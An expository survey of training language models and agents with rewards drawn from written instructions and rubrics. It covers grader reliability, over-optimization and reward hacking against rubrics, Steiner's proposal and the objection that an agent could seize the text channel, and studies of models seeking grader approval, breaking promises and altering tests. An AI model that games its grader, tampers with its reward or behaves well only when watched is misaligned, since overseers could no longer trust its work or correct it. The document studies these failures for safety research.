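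In a case study, Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything to train a language model, again starting from Qwen3-8B. They supplied 2,000 prompts and one principle, that the model should refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. After training, the model refused slightly fewer safe requests. It still refused most unsafe ones, and more often did so constructively. According to GPT-4.1, it also wrote better answers than a model trained on the same prompts with a conventional reward model.

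This is good evidence that one paragraph can define a usable reward. It doesn't show how much the gain depended on that paragraph, because the comparison changed both the reward model and the text. Training two models with the same grader but different principles would have isolated the effect of the text.

A grader may not need special training. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a program extracts written criteria from preference data and gives them to an ordinary Qwen3-8B. With these criteria, the model scored 80.9% and 88.3% on two benchmarks, compared with 78.2% and 82.6% for a trained reward model of the same size. A supervisor can read and edit the criteria, unlike a network's weights.

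### Whether the grader follows the text

Editing the criteria is useful only if the grader's verdicts depend on them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using medical conversations and clinician-written rubrics. They used a language model to reverse the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

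Some of these verdicts may have been right, since an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "states the correct dose" and a reversed criterion that asks for a wrong dose. But the judge also did badly when the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. It was given one answer written to satisfy the criterion and one written to violate it, and it judged both as expected in 37.7% of 493 cases. Bagaria and colleagues say the cause is not a lack of model capacity, but they tested a single small judge, and a small model also wrote the altered criteria and answers. Their results are a good reason to run the same test on any grader before training with it.

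### Checking one constraint at a time

Earlier experiments with games suggested that a program should check each condition of an instruction separately. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for written answers. One of its instructions asks for a poem about a curious cat with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Ordinary code can check these three constraints, but a constraint on style or tone needs a model, which Ren and colleagues train without human labels.

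They start with a plain instruction and add up to five constraints, one at a time. A language model answers each version. Suppose the third constraint is "write in the style of a psychological report". For that constraint, the answer to the version that first includes it is labeled 1, and the answer to the version just before it is labeled 0. These are *pseudo-labels*, since no one has checked whether either answer is in that style. A 7-billion-parameter checker learns to predict the labels from the answer and the constraint, using the same cross-entropy loss as in supervised grounding. The reward for an answer is its average score over all the constraints.

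The pseudo-labels can be wrong, because an answer may satisfy a constraint by chance or fail one it was supposed to follow. But in a sample of 50 groups of answers, the order implied by the labels agreed closely with people's rankings. Training the checker on human labels instead did not significantly improve it. The method still relied on GPT-4o to write the constraints.

Ren and colleagues then compared several reward models with human rankings, using 50 groups of answers with four constraints and 50 with five. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last two columns show how a model trained with each reward scored on two tests of following constraints. Before training, that model scored 61.7 and 41.7.

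| Reward model | Agreement, four constraints | Agreement, five constraints | Seconds per group of five | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint checker (7B) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.3 | 71.7 | 49.1 |
| Bradley-Terry model (7B) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 65.6 | 39.4 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 7.4 | 69.1 | 41.6 |
| QwQ-32B, judging each constraint | 0.78 | 0.75 | 37.1 | 72.5 | 51.1 |

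With five constraints, the checker ranked about 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the Bradley-Terry model, which learns only which of two answers is better. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same method, reports only this five-constraint result. The difference was much smaller in the later test with four constraints, and could be due to chance in a sample of 50 groups. The training results are more persuasive, because training with the Bradley-Terry reward made the model worse at FollowBench.

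QwQ-32B, a larger general model, agreed best with people but took more than 100 times as long. IF-Verifier-7B matched the checker's agreement with five constraints but was a much less useful reward on FollowBench.

Averaging over constraints still gives partial credit, so a poem that meets two of its three constraints can earn about 0.67. Partial credit is less dangerous here than in a maze, because the model submits each answer once and can't collect the same credit again by waiting. Ren and colleagues want partial credit because a reward only for perfect answers would be too rare to learn from.

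Code remained important for the constraints it could check, and removing it lowered the IFEval score by 4.2 points. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) also equip their grader with tools, because language models struggle to verify mechanical constraints just by reading. Their system derives its criteria from the instruction alone, so the answers it grades cannot influence them.

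### Learning from an expert's written feedback

Many tasks have no constraints that capture quality. An expert can recognize a good short story but has no time to read the 100,000 stories a model may write during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether written feedback on a few outputs could teach a weaker grader to stand in for the expert.

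A strong language model served as the expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored the output from 0 to 100. One copy of the weaker model learned to do the task, and another copy supplied its rewards.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for AI alignment research proposals, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

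To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton trained each model directly on the expert's scores for up to about 100,000 outputs. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They report every other method as the share of this gap that it recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Recovering 35% of the gap for stories therefore means gaining about 14 points.

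In the simplest method, the weaker grader used the expert's grading prompt. The expert's scores rose, then started falling within a few hundred training steps because the policy had begun to exploit the grader's mistakes. Stopping training at the peak recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans.

Ye and Benton then tried to repair the grader each time this happened. They trained the policy until the expert's scores fell, collected new critiques, updated the grader and resumed training. They could update the grader by rewriting its prompt or by *fine-tuning* it, which means training its weights further.

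To rewrite the prompt, the strong model read ten outputs, with critiques from the expert and the weaker grader, and wrote a rubric to bring the two graders' judgments closer together. For stories, it wrote 20 candidate rubrics, and the experimenters combined the three that best matched the expert's scores on 800 outputs. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored another 100 outputs to detect over-optimization. Most of the roughly 3,000 expert evaluations went toward choosing rubrics and deciding when to stop training, and only a small share were critiques.

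Fine-tuning trained the grader to reproduce the expert's complete critiques and scores. The smallest version for stories used 3,000 expert evaluations at the start and 1,500 at each update, and the largest used 20,000 and 10,000. Fine-tuning on too few examples made the grader agree with the expert less than before.

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's prompt, no updates | 8% | 39% |
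| Rewritten rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert evaluations | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller versions | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest version | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The savings in expert evaluations are measured against training directly on the expert's scores. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the expert's original prompt. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable grader may gain less from explicit guidance. Adding a few of the expert's critiques to the prompt as examples worked only for stories, and only when each story topic had its own examples. That version also recovered about 35%.

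### Why prompt changes stopped helping

For stories, most of the gain from rubrics came early, and rewriting the rubrics later added little. Nearly every story soon scored close to the maximum under the new rubrics, which left the policy little to learn from. Even when the updated grader's scores correlated with the expert's, training on the grader's scores sometimes lowered the expert's scores.

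Ye and Benton interpret this as a limit on prompting, in that a grader's judgment becomes harder to correct with words once a policy has trained against it. The policy had also changed, and they found over-optimization difficult to reverse. Fine-tuned graders continued to help after several updates, so the expert's critiques still contained useful information. But each fine-tuning update used at least 1,500 critiques, while each rubric used only ten, so the experiment does not show what prompting could achieve with the same amount of feedback.

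The text of the critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader fine-tuned on critiques alone still recovered about 80% of the gap for stories. The experimenters also trained a grader to predict the scores without any text, using as much data as the largest fine-tuned version. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps after every update. However, that grader didn't write out any reasoning before giving a score, which may explain part of its weakness.

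Repeated feedback also produced graders that could be reused to train new policies. A policy trained from scratch recovered the full gap with graders from the second and third rounds, but not with the grader from the first, which had learned only from the original model's stories. Casper and colleagues had cited cases in which preference-based reward models failed when reused this way.

The evidence covers two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. A language model may also learn another model's judgments more easily than a person's, particularly when both models come from the same company, as Haiku and Opus do. The finding that prompting saves resources but is limited is plausible, but the exact savings could be quite different with human experts.

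### Over-optimization against a rubric

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Over-optimization occurs when training raises the bias, for example by making answers longer because the grader gives long answers higher scores. A constant bias does not cause this problem, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers with both the training grader and a stronger one every 20 steps, and treats a widening gap between their scores as the warning sign.

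Mahmoud and colleagues measured this while training Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. They trained one version with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, then used three stronger models to check the results.

Before training, about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments on medical answers gave credit that the stronger models would have refused. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the policy to have newly satisfied, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

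Partial matches were the largest group of errors, at 36%. Typically, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer that had only one. The grading prompt included a rule to accept a criterion only if every part was met, but the grader did not reliably follow it. In other cases, the grader gave credit for things the answer only implied, or because the answer was on the right topic.

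A grader can also give an answer credit just because it claims to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that models learned to include such claims. Stricter regrading, which gave no credit for the claims alone, lowered a rubric score from 0.83 to 0.42.

Even with an accurate grader, training can make answers worse in ways the rubric leaves out. In the medical experiment with the better grader, strong judges favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to including something, and under 9% went to being correct or avoiding a fault.

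A better rubric can recover some of this loss. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training raised a small model's coverage of requirements from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut the appropriateness of its answers from 54.1 to 26.0. With the paper's revised rubrics, coverage rose to 35.0 and appropriateness fell only to 36.8, still below its level before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a stronger grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. If the result holds for other tasks, this measurement could replace many of the expert evaluations that Ye and Benton used to decide when to stop training.

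### What does not carry over to robots and games

A language model can read a written answer directly, but a robot's behaviour has to be described by another program or observed by a vision-language model. If either gets the behaviour wrong, a more precise rubric will not correct the mistake. *AdaPRA* (2026) extends graders from single answers to long sequences of actions and can revise the rubric along the way, but its agents do data science, where much of the work is text and files.

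A language model also starts training with useful abilities. Its first story may be mediocre, but the grader can tell it apart from a worse one. In Montezuma's Revenge, even a grader that reads instructions perfectly would give nearly all of an untrained agent's play the same score. Ren and colleagues also rely on a language model's initial abilities when they create pseudo-labels, since they assume that a model asked to follow a constraint usually can. A robot told to climb down a ladder, by contrast, would at first produce no examples of climbing.

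Speed is another obstacle. Training the humanoid robot on a single pose takes 10 million steps. At the speeds Ren and colleagues measured, scoring those steps one at a time would take their small checker about a week and QwQ-32B more than two years. Grading only whole attempts would be much faster but would make the robot's rewards sparser.

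## Whether written instructions give the supervisor more control

A supervisor who can change an agent's reward by editing a sentence seems to have more control than one who has to collect new comparisons. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The supervisor can read the instruction and revise it.
2. The reward follows what the instruction means.
3. The agent learns to pursue whatever the reward tracks.

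If the second premise fails, the agent practises the wrong behaviour even though the instruction the supervisor reads is correct. If the third fails, the agent may behave well in training but differently elsewhere.

Reward models learned from preferences also rely on the third premise, so that premise doesn't favor instructions. The case for instructions depends on how much the supervisor gains from being able to read them and how much of their meaning is lost when they are converted into rewards.

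### A readable sentence and an unreadable embedding

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which act by calling a language model repeatedly, have the advantage of storing their goals in ordinary language, where a person can inspect them. An instruction that sets a reward has the same advantage. A person can notice that "carry the mug to the table" doesn't mention the laptop in the way, but couldn't find that omission by reading a reward model's weights.

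With similarity matching, however, the reward comes from the instruction's embedding, which no one can read. Editing the sentence changes the reward only as far as it moves the embedding. If g and g′ are the embeddings of the old and new instructions and w is the embedding of an image, all of length 1, then

|w · g′ − w · g| ≤ ‖g′ − g‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(g, g′))

Suppose an instruction and its opposite have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The right-hand side is then 0.2, so reversing the instruction cannot change the reward for any image by more than 0.2. A supervisor can calculate this limit before training. But a high limit doesn't guarantee that reversing the instruction will have much effect, because the two embeddings may differ in a direction that doesn't affect the reward for the images the agent will produce.

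### Checks by a person or a second model

Users can't read the embedding, but they can confirm which states an instruction matches, as in elsciRL. This works when an instruction picks out a few states. When every camera image receives a reward, a person can check only a sample, and images sampled before training may not resemble those the agent sees later. If 1 image in 1,000 receives a false reward, a random sample of 100 will miss the problem about 90% of the time. The agent can then make those images common by learning to seek them out.

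A second model can check far more images than a person can, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each model accepts 20% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, 4% get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, 20% still do. People make different mistakes from models, such as misjudging depth from a single camera, so a person and a model may catch more together than two similar models would.

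When the supervisor is itself an AI, it can write a new instruction for every run and check every attempt. The readable text is then mainly useful to the people responsible for that AI, who can search a log of its instructions. The log shows what the AI asked for but not why, and it may contain thousands of sentences that each look harmless. The AI supervisor and a closely related grader may also agree on an interpretation that a person would reject, and their agreement would look like a successful check.

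### Moving the problem into the language model

In 2020, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent to find and position everyday objects in a simulated room. The agent learned from template-generated commands that were first processed by BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text. When people gave commands in their own words, the agent succeeded well above chance without further training.

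A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, which summarizes research on AI alignment, wrote that language instructions in some ways shift the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to do what people intend, from the agent to the language model. The language model then has to interpret what people mean. The reviewer was commenting on Hill's agent, which received the instruction as an input to its policy and not through its reward, but the comment applies to both approaches.

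The reviewer saw an advantage in this, because developers can test the language model for safety before using it to train an agent. The approach might also compete well with reward modelling, which can require a new reward model for each task. However, people express their wishes badly, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and language may not carry enough information about complex preferences. Even a precise command works only if the language model interprets it correctly, and such models were hard to inspect.

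Separate testing is an advantage, since developers can try thousands of sentences without putting a robot at risk. But interpreting a sentence correctly is only part of grounding it. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a vision-language model supplied the only reward for a robot task called Assemble-Nut. The reward rose during training, yet the robot never completed the task, because it had learned to collect false positive rewards. Testing whether the model interpreted the instruction correctly would not have revealed this problem. Developers would have had to test how accurately it scored images of a robot pursuing the reward.

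The Midas objection is weaker against a language model that can predict what Midas would have wanted. *Natural language alignment* proposes relying on this ability by giving an AI a collection of alignment research and a short command to be aligned in the sense the researchers were trying to describe. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that robust value alignment requires communication in language.

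Even if LaCroix is right, language may not be enough, because a system can interpret a command correctly without having been trained to act on that interpretation. Short commands also weaken the first premise, because they leave the model to fill in more of the goal, so less of it is in the text that the supervisor can read and revise.

### Steiner's shared representation

In 2019, Charlie Steiner, a writer on AI alignment, explored a more ambitious way to connect reward and meaning, in which a system represents language and the world together and chooses actions that make the world fit a description. CLIP similarly represents captions and pictures together, but Steiner wanted sentences to correspond to the system's lasting model of the world, including things outside the camera's view.

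One part of the system compresses sensory data into the shared representation and reconstructs the data from it, and another part does the same with sentences. Both can learn from unlabelled data, so people have to supply fewer labelled pairs of sentences and situations. The designer then writes descriptions of a good outcome, such as people leading interesting lives or having friends. These descriptions pick out a direction in the representation, and the system tries to move the world in that direction.

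Steiner hoped this would give the system human concepts. An image classifier might learn to recognize dogs by the texture of their fur and then fail on a hairless dog. Encouraging the system to form a concept for each word might prevent this kind of mistake for "dog", and perhaps eventually for "human values". The proposal is part of a broader project that Steiner describes in *the artificial intentional stance*. "Intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for how people predict one another by thinking about beliefs and desires instead of atoms, and Steiner wants AI systems to be able to do the same.

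### Control of the text channel

A commenter on the proposal objected that an agent trained to bring about approving text would do best to take control of the text. It could fill its input with reports that people were satisfied, whatever had happened to them.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general problem that an agent maximizing the output of a reward program may have an incentive to alter that program. If the program learns from human feedback, the agent may also have an incentive to influence the feedback. The objection therefore also applies to preference comparisons, where an agent could gain by controlling the judge's choices.

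Steiner replied that the incentive comes mainly from supervised labels. Suppose a person types "the agent is at the foot of the ladder" whenever this appears true, but is wrong 2% of the time. A model that predicts these labels from the agent's real position can be right at most 98% of the time. A model that predicts what the person will type could do better. Training for accuracy therefore favours the second model, and an agent rewarded by it would benefit from controlling the keyboard.

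Steiner thinks unsupervised learning resists an agent's takeover of the text channel because it looks for patterns that language and the world share. After a takeover, the situation would match a sentence about a machine protecting its text channel, not one about satisfied people. The false messages would be part of that situation, and the system could tell them from a true description of it.

This reply is right that the two kinds of training differ, but how much protection the difference gives depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that imagines a future and rates it with its present representation would give the takeover a low rating, but an agent that learns from the reward it receives would still gain if it could alter the program that computes the reward. The agents in most experiments on language-based rewards learn this second way, so better concepts alone would not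 remove their incentive to alter the program.

The agent could also search for situations that the representation wrongly rates as good, without interfering with the text channel. Another reader pointed out that the scheme has no protection against this kind of over-optimization, and Steiner shared the concern. Steiner also doubted that the system would model people in the way they would want. It might work out what to do when someone wants to go to the gym, but not which of a person's conflicting desires should count.

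### How well matching works without labels

Steiner had two doubts about the reply. The first was that, with unlimited computing power, unsupervised learning would also discover how the text physically reaches the system, although Steiner expected it to keep the ordinary link between descriptions and reality as well. The second was that unsupervised learning might match language to the world in any of several ways, so some labels would be needed to pick out the intended one.

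Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) later tested unsupervised matching on images in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They matched image categories to words using only the distances within each group. Pictures of cats should be closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of airplanes, and the same should hold for the words.

More than one match between images and words may fit the same distances. Suppose image groups A and B are a distance of 1 apart, and both are 5 from group C. If "cat" and "dog" are also 1 apart, and both are 5 from "airplane", then C must be the airplanes, but the distances fit equally well whether A is cats and B is dogs or the reverse. A reward for finding the cat might then go to an agent that finds the dog. Across 33 vision models and 27 language models, Schnaus and colleagues found useful matches for many sets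 of categories, but accuracy varied considerably with the categories.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, matched individual images and captions. They split a captioned collection so that no image used for fitting had its own caption among the texts. They tried 21 combinations of vision and text encoders, five times each. When they fitted each combination separately, 68 of the 105 attempts failed, meaning that, on average, more than 5% of captions ranked above the correct one. The quantity the program maximized could be high even when the matches were wrong, so a designer could not rely on it to detect failure.

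Combining the encoders of each type before matching eliminated the failures and cut the average share of captions ranked above the correct one from 14.6% to 1.0%. Among 10,000 captions, that still leaves about 100 ahead of the correct one. Average image classification accuracy across ten datasets rose from 10.9% to 19.6%. An agent trained with a reward this imprecise would have many mistakes to exploit.

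These results support Steiner's idea that language and images share enough structure to match without labels, but also the concern that the matching problem may have more than one solution. In a test on one combination of encoders, adding some correct image-caption pairs made the combined method more accurate, which fits Steiner's reason for keeping labels. Neither experiment included an agent that could alter the images or texts, so neither tested resistance to tampering.

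### Whether the agent learns what the reward tracks

An agent may learn something other than what the instruction asks for, even when the reward follows the instruction perfectly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A supervisor can expose this mistake by moving the coin.

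An agent that pursues the grader's approval is harder to expose, because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this pursuit of approval *reward-seeking* and measure it by changing what a model believes the grader rewards and recording how much its behaviour changes.

Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the method. The researchers train two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If f is the style, the measure is

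grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The two preferences need to conflict because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model may disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognize the claim as a test.

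They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European Union laws. For each version of o3, they trained 36 models to cover every pair of parties in three coding styles and both directions. They tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

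On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, while the gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the other task sets.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

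| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. But the rate fell sharply to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the company's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A similar pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports.

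Later versions might simply remember the documents better. The small gaps between other parties are not enough to rule this out, because a model that had always favoured the grader and was indifferent between the rest would show the same pattern when its memory improved. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations separately and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

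The method was also tested on models trained to please a known party. It identified the right party every time on short Python problems, but on the other three sets of tasks a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks.

### Rewards from instructions and from preferences

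The o3 experiment did not compare instructions with preferences, and its invented documents described an automatic code grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that pursuing the grader's approval is a good strategy under almost any reward, which would include rewards based on either instructions or preferences. But an agent can do this only if it represents the grader in some way. The agents in mazes and Atari games can exploit a faulty reward without representing a grader. The finding applies most directly to language models, including those trained with graders given written criteria.

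Revising the instruction may change a reward-seeking model's behaviour without changing its aim. If the supervisor adds "keep your promises" and the grader enforces it, the model will keep its promises when it expects grading, so the revision will appear to work whenever the supervisor checks. The model might still break promises when it thinks no one is checking. Training with a reward model learned from preferences could produce the same result if the judges favoured honesty.

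Faulty grading may make this worse. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. For the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents used for measurement did not mention altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than that. If the same happens with graders that misread instructions, rewarding partial matches could teach a model to pursue the grader's approval as well as the partial matches themselves.

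Learning from preferences adds a further difficulty, because the judge may also be the user. A model that optimizes for the judge's approval and one that optimizes for the user's benefit would then behave alike until the judge made a mistake, such as approving a robot hand that only appeared to hold a ball. The o3 experiment cannot test this case, because it separates the grader's wishes from the user's. A test would have to separate what the judge approves from what the judge would want with better information.

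Instructions make one such test easier to design. A supervisor could keep the instruction "climb down the ladder" but lead the agent to believe that the grader also accepts the window. An agent that chooses the window is following the grader instead of the instruction. Stating in the prompt that the grader accepts the window would be unreliable, however, because the agent might recognize the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.5 recognized a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.
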